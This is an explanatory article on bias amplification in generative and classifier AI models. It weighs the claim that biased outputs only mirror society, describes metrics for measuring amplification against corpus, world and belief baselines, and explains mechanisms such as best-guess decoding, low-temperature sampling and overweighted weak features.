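# Bias amplification and the claim that biased AI outputs only mirror society

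## What does it mean to say that a biased model only mirrors society?

Generative AI models, such as those behind chatbots and image generators, learn from enormous collections of text and images made by people. Their outputs often tie jobs, crimes or personal traits to particular groups, for example by making a nurse a woman and a judge a white man. When journalists or researchers point this out, the makers of these systems and many onlookers often reply with the *mirror defence*, the claim that a biased output is acceptable, or not the model's fault, because it only reflects society as it is.

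One reply to the claim that a biased model only mirrors society is to measure whether it does. Researchers have often found *bias amplification*, where a model's outputs are more skewed than a stated baseline, in the same direction. Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023) examined 300 pictures made by the image generator Stable Diffusion for each of 14 occupations. The reporters classified about 3% of the pictured judges as women, but women make up 34% of judges in the United States. If findings like this hold up, the mirror defence has a factual problem, because the model exaggerates society's inequalities, regardless of whether a model ought to reflect an unequal society.

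### From society to output

A lot happens between a society and a picture on a screen. Take an invented trade, the lampwright, with invented figures.

| Link in the chain | What one would count there | Share of women |
|---|---|---|
| Society | Everyone who works as a lampwright | 40% |
| Records | Lampwrights in news stories, stock photographs, novels and websites | 30% |
| Training corpus | Lampwrights in the records that a developer collects and keeps | 28% |
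| Model | The probability the model gives to a woman when a request leaves gender open | 20% |
| Output | Lampwrights in the pictures that users get | 6% |

The request here is something like "a lampwright at work". This is an *underspecified prompt*, meaning that it leaves out an attribute the picture must show, in this case gender. The last two rows can differ because a model holds probabilities, and the software that turns them into a picture may favour the more likely option.

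There are real examples of each of these steps. The sociologist Douglas Guilbeault and his colleagues studied the step from society to its records. They examined over 1.4 million online images and videos and found that they show women as younger than men, especially in well-paid occupations. Forbes India's *AI and online images are reflecting flawed views of working women* reports that there is broadly no evidence of such an age gap in employment. *Bias Amplification Chains in ML-based Systems with an Application to Credit Scoring*, by Buda, Coraglia and colleagues, covers the step from a population to a training set. It compares a well-known German credit dataset, which is 30% women, with the German population, which is about 51% women. Some of that gap may just be due to the passage of time, because the population figures are from 2024 and the loans are from the 1970s. For the step from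 training data to predictions, Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019) describe "overamplification" in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*. A model picks up a small difference between groups and makes it much larger, which they stress can happen even when the data are a fair sample with correct labels.

The drift can go in either direction. Newspapers might photograph the few women in a trade disproportionately often, or a developer might rebalance the corpus. But anyone who calls the output a mirror of society is making a claim about every step between society and the output.

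### Three claims in one

Someone who says that a biased model only mirrors society is usually offering an explanation, a description and a justification at once. They mean that the skew came from the data, that the output matches reality, and that the output is therefore acceptable, or at least that nobody at the company is to blame for it.

The claim that a biased model only mirrors society can be true as an explanation but false as a description. Suppose 40% of lampwrights are women, but only 6% of the lampwrights a model draws are women, mainly because its corpus contained few. The corpus explains the direction of the skew, but the description is false because the model's share is far below the real one. If the model had drawn women 40% of the time, the description would be true, but a teacher who wanted pictures for a careers leaflet could still reasonably object to it as a justification.

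People who make this defence vary a good deal in how much of it they assert. In June 2016 an American teenager, Kabir Alli, posted a video of two Google image searches. "Three white teenagers" returned cheerful stock photographs, and "three black teenagers" returned a large number of police mugshots. HuffPost UK's *Three Black Teenagers* reports that Google's spokesperson called the results "a reflection of content from across the web" and said they did not reflect the company's own opinions or beliefs. This was a fairly careful statement, because Google did not claim that the web portrays black teenagers accurately.

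Commentators were less careful. Quartz made the defence in a headline, *Google search isn't racist, society is*. In The Guardian's *The 'three black teenagers' search shows it is society, not Google* (2016), Antoine Allen traced the mugshots to news sites and the smiling photos to stock agencies, and concluded: "So, is Google racist? No. But society is still racist." He treated an explanation of where the images came from as grounds for clearing Google. Yet his own evidence casts doubt on the idea that the results faithfully reflect society. He cites the campaign group Color of Change, which found that black people made up 51% of those arrested for violent crime in New York City, while arrests of black people received 75% of the news coverage. A search engine that reproduced this coverage perfectly would still overstate black people's share of the arrests.

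The plainest company version came from Prisma Labs, whose portrait app Lensa went viral in late 2022. When Polygon asked about bias, the company answered that Stable Diffusion had learned from unfiltered internet data, that neither Prisma nor Stable Diffusion's creator, Stability AI, "could consciously apply any representation biases", and that "Essentially, AI is holding a mirror to our society." The statement makes, or nearly makes, all three claims. It also shifts what the model is said to reflect, from online data to the biases of humankind to "our society". *A.I. is holding a mirror to our society* (Miltner, 2024), a study of how the press covered Lensa, takes its title from the statement. In a similar statement to TechCrunch, quoted in The Latch's *Lensa AI*, Prisma's chief executive, Andrey Usoltsev, acknowledged the possibility of societal biases.

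Ryan Steed, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University who studied image-generation algorithms, disputed the use of this claim to excuse a model's developers. "Someone has to choose the training data," he told MIT Technology Review (2022), and someone also decides whether to mitigate the biases. His point counts against the excuse even if the model does only mirror society.

Stability AI's reply to the Bloomberg audit was narrower than Prisma's. Bloomberg had compared the pictures with the American workforce, but the company's spokesperson answered with a claim about datasets, saying that AI models have "inherent biases that are representative of the datasets they are trained on". The company also said that it planned models trained on data from particular countries, to reduce biases caused by "overrepresentation in general datasets". That comes close to conceding that the general datasets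 don't represent the world accurately.

Yann LeCun's remarks of June 2020 made only the explanatory claim, though at first sight they look like the mirror defence. Usually only one sentence is quoted, "ML systems are biased when data is biased", which LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, posted after a tool for sharpening blurry faces turned a pixelated Barack Obama into a white man. He said that the system had learned from a collection of mainly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. He did not suggest that the faces matched any real population or that the result was fine. When the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru challenged him, he wrote that he was "absolutely *not*" reducing the harms to dataset bias, listed the model's architecture, its objective and its deployment among other causes, and recommended equalising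 the categories during training. In the same exchange, which The Gradient reproduces at length, the language researcher Yoav Goldberg made the amplification reply, objecting that systems had many times turned a small bias in the data into a larger one.

Researchers still explain a model's bias by saying that it mirrors society. In UOC's *AI avoids sexism, but still discriminates based on age*, the researcher Mireia Fernández-Ardèvol suggests that five popular chatbots handle gender more cautiously than age because society takes sexism more seriously than ageism. She treats this as a fault and does not imply that the explanation excuses it.

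### What is the mirror pointed at?

The word "society" could refer to any of three things that a model might match. The *corpus baseline* is the frequencies in the model's training data. The *world baseline* is the frequencies in a real population, such as those reported in official labour statistics. The *belief baseline* is what people think the frequencies are, as measured by surveys or experiments. For the lampwrights, the corpus baseline is 28% and the world baseline is 40%. Suppose a survey found that people guess 33%, which would be the belief baseline.

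A model that drew women 28% of the time would then match its corpus exactly and still understate the share of women in the trade. Some people who use the mirror comparison recognize this difference between the data and society. LaToya Shambo, who runs a digital marketing firm, told The Markup (2020) that Google was holding up a mirror *to the internet* when it associated Black, Latina and Asian "girls" with pornography. She thought pornography companies had been more effective at producing content that Google could match to those words. Leonardo Nicoletti, one of the two Bloomberg reporters, said in Marketplace's *Is AI more biased than humans?* (2023) that the internet "is not a representation of the real world". Christoph Schuhmann, a co-founder of LAION, the nonprofit behind Stable Diffusion's training data, argues only that image generators naturally reflect the world of White people.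 beSpacific's *This is how AI image generators see the world* excerpts a newspaper report in which he attributes this to a data supplier that does not focus on China and India, which have the most web users.

A model's outputs should be compared with people's beliefs about society as well as with society itself, because people write down what they assume as well as what they observe. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) made both comparisons in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*. They gave four language models sentences such as one in which a doctor phones a nurse "because she was late", where "she" could be either person, and asked who was late. They chose the occupations using English speakers' earlier ratings of how male or female each job is, because they expected training text to follow those perceptions more closely than official statistics. The models' choices fitted the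 perceptions better than the employment figures, and were more skewed than either. Anyone who accepts that result and still says the models mirror society has to specify whether they mirror the workforce or stereotypes about it, and also explain the extra skew.

### The case for leaving the output alone

A serious defence of models that mirror society begins with accuracy. If 40% of lampwrights are women, a model that says half are misinforms a labour economist or a girl thinking of entering the trade. Similarly, an image generator that gives every company a perfectly mixed board of directors gives a false idea of who runs companies. Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023) make a moderate version of this argument in *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*. They argue that a realistic view of society already contains gender disparities, so researchers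 should check models against census figures as well as against equality, the only standard most earlier work had used.

The other half of the position is that changing the output leaves the inequality in place and removes one of the places where people could see it. According to HuffPost UK, Allen made this argument about the teenagers. He said that if campaigners got Google to reorder its results, staged photographs of models would replace the mugshots. He preferred that people create, share and search for better stories, so that the results would change because the material had changed. Shah and colleagues report a similar complaint among researchers, that technical corrections are cosmetic because the underlying cause is biased language in society. One could add that whoever corrects an output has to decide what the corrected world looks like, and users may never learn who decided or how.

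The objection that correcting a model's output is cosmetic assumes that the uncorrected output is accurate. Shah and colleagues respond, roughly, that when the learning process has enlarged a difference, correcting it removes an error that did not come from society.

### The amplification argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The mirror defence justifies a skewed output by a description: the output is acceptable because it matches a baseline, whether the corpus, the world or people's beliefs.
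2. An output matches a baseline only if its skew is about as large as the baseline's.
3. In many cases that researchers have measured, the outputs are more skewed than the baseline, in the same direction.
4. So in those cases the outputs do not match the baseline, and the description is false.
5. A justification that rests on a false description fails.
6. Therefore, in those cases, the mirror defence fails, whatever one thinks about the ethics of reflecting an unequal society.

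For the lampwrights, 6% is below all three baselines, so the defender cannot rescue the claim by switching baselines. If the model had drawn women 28% of the time, its output would have mirrored the corpus but not the world. The argument does not rule out the data as an explanation for the skew, since the direction of a skew can come from the data even when its size does not. Premise 3 depends on the measurements, and a defender who never meant to claim a match would dispute premise 1.

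### Descriptive and prescriptive targets

The dispute rests on a choice about what a developer should require of a model. A *descriptive target* requires outputs to match some state of affairs as it is, while a *prescriptive target* requires them to meet a value-based standard, such as equal treatment. In a hundred pictures of lampwrights, about 40 would show women under a descriptive target tied to the world baseline, and about 50 would under a prescriptive target of equal representation.

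*Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that any judgment of bias presupposes a normative baseline, and that critics often fail to state theirs. Shah and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of bias as a departure from an "ideal distribution" that the researcher must choose for each application. They acknowledge that the real distribution may be unknown or one that few people would call ideal, and that it can be easier to agree on a direction of change than on a number. A more representative corpus does not remove the need for this choice. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (2024) argues that balancing training data across social groups can bring a model closer to a society's general viewpoints, but acknowledges that this does not ensure a match with that society's moral aspirations.

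People often want a system both to reflect its sources and to treat people fairly. In 2016 Danny Sullivan, the founding editor of the trade publication Search Engine Land, told KREM that Google should ask itself how to balance reflecting the web with treating people fairly and not reinforcing things.

Touileb and colleagues scored the same models against both kinds of target. They took occupations from the national statistics of France, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States, put them into template sentences with the gendered word blanked out, and recorded which words ten language models favoured for the blank. Their normative score is the percentage of occupations for which a model came out between 45% and 55% for either gender. Their descriptive score is the percentage for which it agreed with the census on whether the job is mostly female, mostly male or balanced. On the American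 occupations, the large version of BERT, an early Google language model, scored about 12% on the normative measure and 49% on the descriptive one. The large version of RoBERTa, a related model, scored 0.3% and 43%. But RoBERTa agreed with the census only on jobs that women dominate, which is the result one would expect from a model that leaned female on nearly every job in the list.

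## How is exaggeration measured, and against what?

The third premise of the amplification argument is that outputs are often more skewed than their baseline. Testing it requires measuring the skew in both and comparing the two. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) developed a way to do this for models that label photographs. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) credits them with the first use of the term "bias amplification".

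### Counting cooks

Zhao and colleagues used two collections of photographs from the web. The first, imSitu, shows activities, and the model has to name the activity and identify who or what fills each role in it, such as the person cooking, the food and the tool. The researchers kept 212 human activities, in about 60,000 pictures. With the second, MS-COCO, the model has to list the objects in a picture and give the person's gender. The researchers took the gender labels from the captions and looked at 66 kinds of object.

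Their bias score is a simple share:

> bias toward women in cooking = pictures of a woman cooking ÷ pictures of a woman or a man cooking

The score is b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′), where c(o, g) is the number of pictures that combine activity or object o with gender g, and the sum runs over both genders. The researchers calculated the score from the human labels on the training pictures, and again from the model's labels on pictures it had not seen. Women made up 66% of the cooks in the training pictures and 84% of the cooks in the model's labels, so the model amplified the skew by 18 percentage points.

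The paper's abstract gives 33% and 68% for the same result. These figures are the gaps between women's share and men's share, first in the training pictures and then in the model's labels. Men's share was about 33% in training and 16% in the labels. The result is easy to misquote because 33% is both the gap and men's share in the training pictures.

To get one number for a whole collection, the researchers took the majority gender for each activity or object, subtracted its training share from its share in the model's labels, and averaged the differences. The average was 5 percentage points for activities and 3.6 for objects. For activities in which one gender had at least about 70% of the training pictures, it was 7.2. But only 46% of the activities showed any amplification, so some large increases must have pulled the average up. In pictures of people serving, for example, women's share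 rose from 60% to 88%.

According to the survey, this measure does not depend on whether one thinks men and women should appear equally often. A model that labels nearly every cook a woman scores zero if the same share of cooks were labelled women in the training pictures. This makes the measure well suited to testing the mirror defence.

### Ovens and keyboards

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, reanalyzed the MS-COCO predictions released by Zhao and colleagues and found that the original measure sometimes gets the direction of a bias wrong. Men made up 56% of the people in pictures with ovens, so the measure treats ovens as skewed toward men. But men made up about 71% of the people in the whole dataset, so ovens were actually associated with women more than expected. The model strengthened that association, lowering men's share of the oven pictures by 10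 points in its predictions. The original measure gives this change a score of −0.10, which would indicate a reduction in bias.

The original measure also can't show which of the model's predictions went wrong. Men's share of the keyboard pictures rose from 70% to 83%, either because the model predicted a keyboard when the picture showed a man, or because it predicted a man when the picture showed a keyboard. Wang and Russakovsky used the true labels to separate the two. The model found keyboards in 0.20% of the pictures of men, when the true figure was 0.32%, so it was not adding keyboards to pictures of men. But it labeled 78% of the people with keyboards as men, when 70% were, so the error was in how it predicted gender.

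Their directional measure deals with both problems. For each pair of a group a and an object or activity t, they first check whether the two occur together in the training data more often than chance would produce, that is, whether P(a and t) is greater than P(a) × P(t). This takes account of how common the group is overall. They then calculate a difference, Δ, in one of two ways:

- **From group to task:** Δ = P(model predicts t, given a) − P(t, given a)
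- **From task to group:** Δ = P(model predicts a, given t) − P(a, given t)

Δ enters the average unchanged if a and t are positively correlated in the training data, and with its sign reversed if they aren't. A model that makes a rare combination even rarer therefore also gets a positive score. Each direction has its own average.

Wang and Russakovsky tested this by covering the people in the photographs. The original measure nearly doubled, from 0.010 to 0.019, which would suggest that hiding people's gender had made the model more biased. The two new scores show why it rose. The group-to-task score fell slightly, from 0.001 to −0.005, because the model had less information about the person when it guessed the objects. The task-to-group score rose from 0.027 to 0.049, because the model now had to guess the person's gender from the objects.

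They also found that most of the original effect on objects depended on a cutoff. The model had labeled 75.6% of the people as men, but only 71.2% were. When they adjusted the cutoff so that the model predicted the right overall share of men, average amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001, lower than the 0.021 that Zhao and colleagues had reached with special constraints. Amplification can also vary a lot between training runs that are equally accurate, yet 25 of the 48 recent fairness papers that Wang and Russakovsky checked included a fairness result without error bars. A small amplification score from a single run is therefore weak support for the third premise.

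### One output, two baselines

A photograph of a cook has a correct label, but a request for "an engineer" has no correct gender. For image generators, researchers therefore compare shares over many pictures. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measure how far each share is from an even split:

> amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Here G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures for an occupation, and T is the percentage in the training pictures. If women are 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the generated ones, those shares are 25 and 40 points from an even split, so amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points. Seshadri and colleagues average this over occupations and over four wordings of the request.

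They leave out occupations where the majority gender changes. If the model drew 80% women instead of 10%, the formula would give 30 − 25 = 5 points of amplification, even though the model had reversed the skew. But the oven problem remains, because the formula treats 50% as neutral whatever the overall share of women in the corpus.

The same formula works with any baseline. In another invented trade, that of the kilnwright, women are 40% of real workers, 25% of those in a model's corpus and 30% of those in the pictures it generates.

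| Baseline | Its distance from 50 | The output's distance from 50 | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus, 25% women | 25 | 20 | −5 points |
| World, 40% women | 10 | 20 | +10 points |

The model makes the trade look less male than its training data does, but more male than it really is. A developer who says the model is less biased than its data and a critic who says it exaggerates the real imbalance are therefore both right.

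In a real case with figures for all three links, the skew grows at both steps. Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, tested three programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. They wrote 720 sentences covering 60 occupations, such as one about a paramedic who treats a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", and varied only the pronoun. According to American labour statistics, 38.5% of managers were women. All three programs consult a list of word counts from web news, in which only 5.18% of mentions of "manager" were female. The programs never matched a female pronoun to the manager.

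The news text accounts for about 33 of the 38.5 points between the workforce and the programs' answers, and the programs add only about 5. For managers, then, most of the skew does come from the data, but the answers still represent the workforce very poorly.

These figures are less precise than their decimals suggest. Each program was tested on only four sentences that paired "manager" with a female pronoun, so its zero is based on four answers. The word counts cover only part of what the programs learned from, so they are an approximate corpus baseline. The labour-force figure also depends on the source. Rudinger and colleagues used statistics for 2015, while *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution: Evaluation and Debiasing Methods* (2018), which introduced a similar test called WinoBias, used statistics for 2017 and put women at 43% of managers. That difference is nearly as large as the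 gap between the news text and the programs, but much smaller than the gap between the workforce and the text.

### A shift and a slope

With figures for many occupations, researchers can test whether a model shows too few women in every occupation or exaggerates each occupation's existing gender imbalance. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) plotted women's share of Google image search results for 45 occupations against women's share of the actual jobs. If the results matched the workforce, every occupation would lie on the diagonal, which has a slope of 1.

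A *shift* moves the whole line up or down. A slope above 1 means the error grows as the real skew grows. The invented figures below show a shift of 5 points against women, a slope of 1.5 around the 50% mark, and both combined.

| Women in the real job | Shift only | Slope only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| 50% | 45% | 50% | 45% |
| 80% | 75% | 95% | 90% |

In the job with 20% women, the two errors add up and the output shows no women. In the job with 80% women, the errors offset each other, so the output is closer to reality than the slope alone would put it. Kay and colleagues found a slight version of this pattern in the search results. In practice, researchers fit an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line because a share can't go below 0% or above 100%.

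van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, used the same method on more than 1.5 million fictional workers that four language models invented for 41 occupations. They report the slope as its difference from 1, so a positive number means exaggeration.

The size of the shift depends on where it is measured. Kay and colleagues measured it at an occupation with 50% women, while van der Linden and colleagues measured it at the median occupation, which had about 36% women. The "slope only" column shows no shift at 50%, but a job with 36% women would come out at 29%, 7 points too low. Part of what looks like a general tilt against women can therefore be exaggeration, and two studies can report different shifts for the same behaviour.

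### Concentration

van der Linden and colleagues also measured how much the outputs vary within each occupation. The *top-1 share* is the proportion of outputs that fall into the most common category. *Entropy* takes all the categories into account, using the formula −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each category. With two genders, entropy is 0 when every output is the same and 1 when they split evenly. With the four racial groups in the study, the maximum is 2.

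The real kilnwrights have a top-1 share of 60% and an entropy of 0.97. The model's kilnwrights are somewhat more uniform, with a top-1 share of 70% and an entropy of 0.88. In some of the real results, the gap was much larger. For the models from DeepSeek and Mistral, the median top-1 share for gender was 100%, so in a typical occupation every fictional worker had the same gender.

Neither entropy nor top-1 share shows the direction of a skew. Women are 23% of American chefs, but all four models generated mostly female chefs. A set of chefs that was 77% women would have the same entropy and top-1 share as the real workforce, even though the majority had changed from men to women. Researchers who use these measures have to check separately which group is in the majority.

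### What an average can hide

Suppose the model that draws 30% women among kilnwrights also draws 30% women in a second trade, where the real figure is 20%. It exaggerates the first skew by 10 points and reduces the second by 10. Its average amplification is zero, even though it gets both trades wrong.

Wang and Russakovsky tested FitBERT, a version of BERT that fills in blanks, on sentences about occupations and pronouns. They scored the same answers against several baselines. The task-to-group score was 0.137 against an equal split between "he" and "she", 0.037 against the text of Wikipedia, and −0.125 against American labour statistics. By the last score, FitBERT does not amplify the skew of the workforce. But it favoured "he" across occupations, which exaggerated the skew of some and reduced that of others, and these errors roughly cancelled out in the average.

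Pooling models can have a similar effect. In the study by van der Linden and colleagues, the pooled shift was 6.1 points against women, although three of the four models had a shift in women's favour when fitted separately.

Dora Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022), in *Men Also Do Laundry*, propose averaging absolute rather than signed differences. They trained models on altered pictures of handwritten digits. In one model, the bias score rose by 0.61 for one feature and fell by 0.60 for another, but the older measure was about zero because the two changes nearly cancelled. Absolute differences would have exposed both errors. Their average is a better measure of whether a model mirrors its data, since a faithful model would score zero and any error would raise the score. But a model that halves every skew also gets a high score, so the average can't show that a model exaggerates without the signed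 difference for each occupation.

Even a full list of signed differences can miss amplification in combinations of features if it covers one feature at a time. In imSitu, pictures of people unloading things lean male, as do pictures taken indoors, but pictures of people unloading things indoors lean female because women are often shown with laundry or dishes. In a test with digits, Dora Zhao and colleagues balanced each feature individually between two groups but left combinations of features skewed. The older measures found no amplification, although one combination had gone from 80% in one group to 92%.

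## Why would a model trained to fit its data exaggerate it?

Bias amplification is puzzling at first, because standard training penalizes it. A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in its training text. Each prediction has a *log loss* of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The loss is small when q is close to 1 and grows without limit as q approaches 0. Models that label photographs usually learn from the same kind of loss.

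Suppose that women are 28% of the lampwrights in a training corpus, as in the invented example above, and that nothing else in the text hints at a lampwright's gender. A model that gives a woman probability q then has an average loss of

> L(q) = −0.28 log q − 0.72 log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.28/q + 0.72/(1 − q), which equals zero only when q = 0.28. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.593 at 28%, 0.611 at 20% and 0.832 at 6%, so a model that understates the share of women does worse at its own training task. The same algebra works for any other share. If training reached the minimum, and a program then drew answers at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, about 28% of the lampwrights in the outputs would be women. That would be a *distributional match*, meaning that the shares found over many outputs agree with the shares in a baseline. (The relevant baseline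 is the share among training examples that resemble the request, which may differ from the share in the whole corpus.)

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, prove a more general version of this result. They consider the chance that two answers to the same request match, which rises as the answers become more concentrated. In the lampwright corpus that chance is 0.28² + 0.72², or about 0.60, and for a model that gives women 6% it is about 0.89. By their theorem, the gap between the two figures, here 0.29, can't exceed the square root of the model's excess loss, which is its loss above the minimum. The excess loss here is about 0.24, so the limit is 0.49. As the excess loss approaches zero, so does the amount by which the model can exaggerate.

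Amplification therefore needs a cause. It could come from how a program picks an answer from the model's probabilities, from training that stops before the loss reaches its minimum, or from later training toward some other goal.

### Always giving the most probable answer

A program can return the most probable answer every time, called a *best-guess answer*, instead of drawing answers at random. If a model assigns a 67% probability to the answer being a man, the program will then return a man 100% of the time. The outputs will exaggerate the corpus as much as possible, even if the model's probabilities match it exactly.

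People build systems that always give the most likely answer because they make fewer mistakes. Suppose 67% of the people photographed doing some activity are men, and a photo labeler has no other useful information about gender. Always answering "man" makes it right 67% of the time, while answering "man" at random 67% of the time makes it right only about 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33²). A developer who measures success by accuracy will usually end up with a system that gives its best guess, whether or not that is a reasonable thing to ask for.

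Most photographs contain some evidence, so the majority's share rises without reaching 100%. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2019) calculates how far it rises for the most accurate classifier possible when the measurements of two classes overlap, so that the classifier sometimes has to guess. The table applies the paper's formula to a case where 75% of the examples belong to the larger class. The distance between the classes is in standard deviations.

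| Distance between the two classes | Share of answers that name the larger class |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 1 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 99% |

As the evidence gets weaker, the classifier relies more on the fact that one class is more common. Bringing its answers back to 75% would make it less accurate, so Leino and colleagues call this kind of amplification unavoidable, though that holds only if the goal is the most accurate answer to each individual case. They also found it in real diabetes records, where 66% of patients belonged to the larger class and a simple classifier overpredicted that class by 8 percentage points.

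This mechanism does not depend on the model's age or type. It applies to a current chatbot whenever the software running it picks the most probable word at each step.

### Sampling at low temperature

Most text generators can also be set somewhere between drawing in proportion and always taking the top answer. The setting is called the *temperature*, T. For two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, the chance of getting the first one becomes

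> p_T = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

Sampling at temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T. A temperature of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares them, so odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, and a 70% share becomes about 84%.

| Share in the model's probabilities | T = 0.7 | T = 0.5 | T close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 60% | 100% |
| 70% | 77% | 84% | 100% |
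| 90% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

An even split stays even at any temperature above zero, but lowering the temperature below 1 makes every other split more lopsided.

With text, the effect is less predictable, because the temperature applies to each word and not to the gender of the person described. A low temperature favours the most common single word, which may belong to the less common group. For example, a model might start a story about a lampwright with the name James 40% of the time, and with Mary, Anna or Ruth 20% of the time each. At a temperature of 1, women get 60% of the stories. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, so James has a weight of 0.16 and the three women's names have 0.04 each, or 0.12 together. Men now get 57% of the stories.

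Many programs also discard the least probable words before drawing one. This can remove a rare option completely, whereas a low temperature only makes it rarer.

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models in *Sampling More, Getting Less* and found that raising the temperature mostly doesn't fix this exaggeration. The models put most of their probability on a few valid answers, and the other valid answers were mixed with nonsense in a long tail of unlikely outputs. A higher temperature moved probability into the whole tail, and much of it went to nonsense. Cutting off the tail removed valid answers as well.

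### Probabilities that are already too skewed

Findings by Banayeeanzade and colleagues suggest that a model's probabilities can already be too concentrated before any software picks an answer. When they asked GPT-5.5 to name a random city, for example, it repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile". But they compare models against an even spread over all valid answers. A model that perfectly copied a lopsided corpus would also fail that test, so their results show concentration but not necessarily that the model exaggerated its corpus.

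Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, compared a model's probabilities with its training data. They worked with imSitu, the photographs of activities that Zhao and colleagues had used, and expected the exaggeration to come from forcing the model to choose one label. If a model gives a 60% probability that a cook is a woman, it must output "woman", and the 40% probability that the cook is a man isn't counted. So they added up the probabilities instead of the final labels.

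On average, the skew was still 3.2 percentage points greater in the probabilities than in the training data, and 9.7 points greater in the final labels. The 9.7-point figure is about double what Zhao and colleagues had reported for the same collection. The probabilities differed from the training share by more than 5 points for 109 activities, and the final labels did so for 173.

Jia and colleagues then adjusted the probabilities to match the training shares. The average amplification fell from 3.2 points to −0.5 in the probabilities, and from 9.7 to 6.7 in the final labels. About two thirds of the amplification in the labels therefore remained even with no average amplification left in the probabilities, which suggests that the forced choice was the larger cause. The adjustment barely changed accuracy, which went from 23.2% to 23.1%.

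They could not say why the probabilities were too skewed in the first place, but they suspected that a key reason was *overfitting*, in which a model memorizes its training pictures instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. The probabilities became more extreme as the model started to overfit.

#### When the group is easier to see than the task

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues looked for the causes in an artificial setting where they could control the bias exactly. They took a standard collection of small photographs, divided its categories at random into two classes, and trained models to tell which class a picture belonged to. Some of the pictures were inverted, as in a photographic negative, to stand in for a social group. In a typical experiment, they inverted 20% of one class and 80% of the other, so inversion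 was a useful clue to the class but had no real connection to it.

The models amplified the link between inversion and class whenever the link was real but imperfect. Several things changed how much:

- **Size of the model.** Amplification was lowest for models of middling capacity. Hall and colleagues think that small models fall back on inversion because it is easy to detect, while large ones can detect both the object and the inversion and use the second to become more confident.
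- **Amount of training data.** Beyond a certain point, more data reduced amplification. Very small training sets also reduced it, probably because the models failed to learn the link at all.
- **Length of training.** Amplification was strongest early on, when the models had learned to spot inversion but not yet the objects.

The link between overconfidence and amplification was weak. A model is overconfident if, say, the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right less than 90% of the time. Among the larger models, overconfidence and amplification rose together, which fits what Jia and colleagues suspected. Among the smaller ones, amplification fell as overconfidence rose, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation.

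Hall and colleagues' clearest result was that exaggeration depended on how easy the group was to recognize. When they swapped the roles, so that the models had to detect inversion and the objects served as the groups, the models understated the link early in training instead of exaggerating it. In another experiment, they blended two photographs, one showing the class and the other the group, and varied how visible each was. The models understated the link when the group was faint and exaggerated it when the group was much more visible than the class.

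If this carries over to photographs of people, we would expect models to amplify bias wherever a person's gender is easier to recognize than their activity, as it might be in a small picture of someone at a sink. But Hall and colleagues tested only image models choosing between two classes, and they counted final labels rather than probabilities, so some of the amplification they measured may come from the forced choice. They suggest studying language models in future work.

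#### Many weak clues

Leino and colleagues found a cause that can skew a model's predictions even when its training data represent each group equally. In their example, a model guesses gender from photographs of faces. Long hair, eyeliner, purses, smiling and necklaces are slightly more common among women, but only a few clues, such as neckties and mustaches, suggest a man. If the model gives the weak clues too much weight, it will label too many people as women.

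In this example with invented weights, positive scores mean "woman" and negative scores mean "man". A necktie should subtract 0.8 from the score, and each weak clue, here a smile, long hair or a necklace, should add 0.1. A man with all three weak clues and a necktie should then score −0.5, and the model should label him correctly. If the model instead adds 0.3 for each weak clue, his score becomes +0.1, and it labels him a woman. Few weak clues could cause the opposite mistake of labeling a woman as a man.

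The excess weight comes from the training method. *Gradient descent*, which adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, made the weights on weak clues too large when data were scarce. These weights shrank to their proper size as the data grew. In an artificial dataset with two equal classes and 1,000 weak clues, nearly all pointing the same way, the trained models overpredicted one class by 24 percentage points. Other training methods produced less of this error.

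Leino and colleagues also found the error in a deep network, the type of model behind most modern AI. They trained it to predict whether people had labeled a face "attractive", a label given to about half the pictures. The network overpredicted the larger class by 7.7 points. When they removed the less influential clues from its last layer, the overprediction fell to 0.2 points and accuracy rose slightly, from 79.6% to 79.9%. But the clues were split almost evenly between the two classes, so an imbalance in the number of clues doesn't explain the result very well. The researchers call their results on deep networks somewhat surprising.

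Whatever the mechanism, the rise in accuracy suggests that this part of the skew misrepresented the data. Leino and colleagues note that removing such bias makes a model more faithful to its training data.

#### Do current language models make these errors?

The studies by Jia, Hall, Leino and their colleagues tested classifiers, not models that generate text. Language models learn from far more data, which should reduce the errors caused by scarcity. But a particular occupation may appear in only a small part of a corpus, so scarcity could still cause errors about that occupation.

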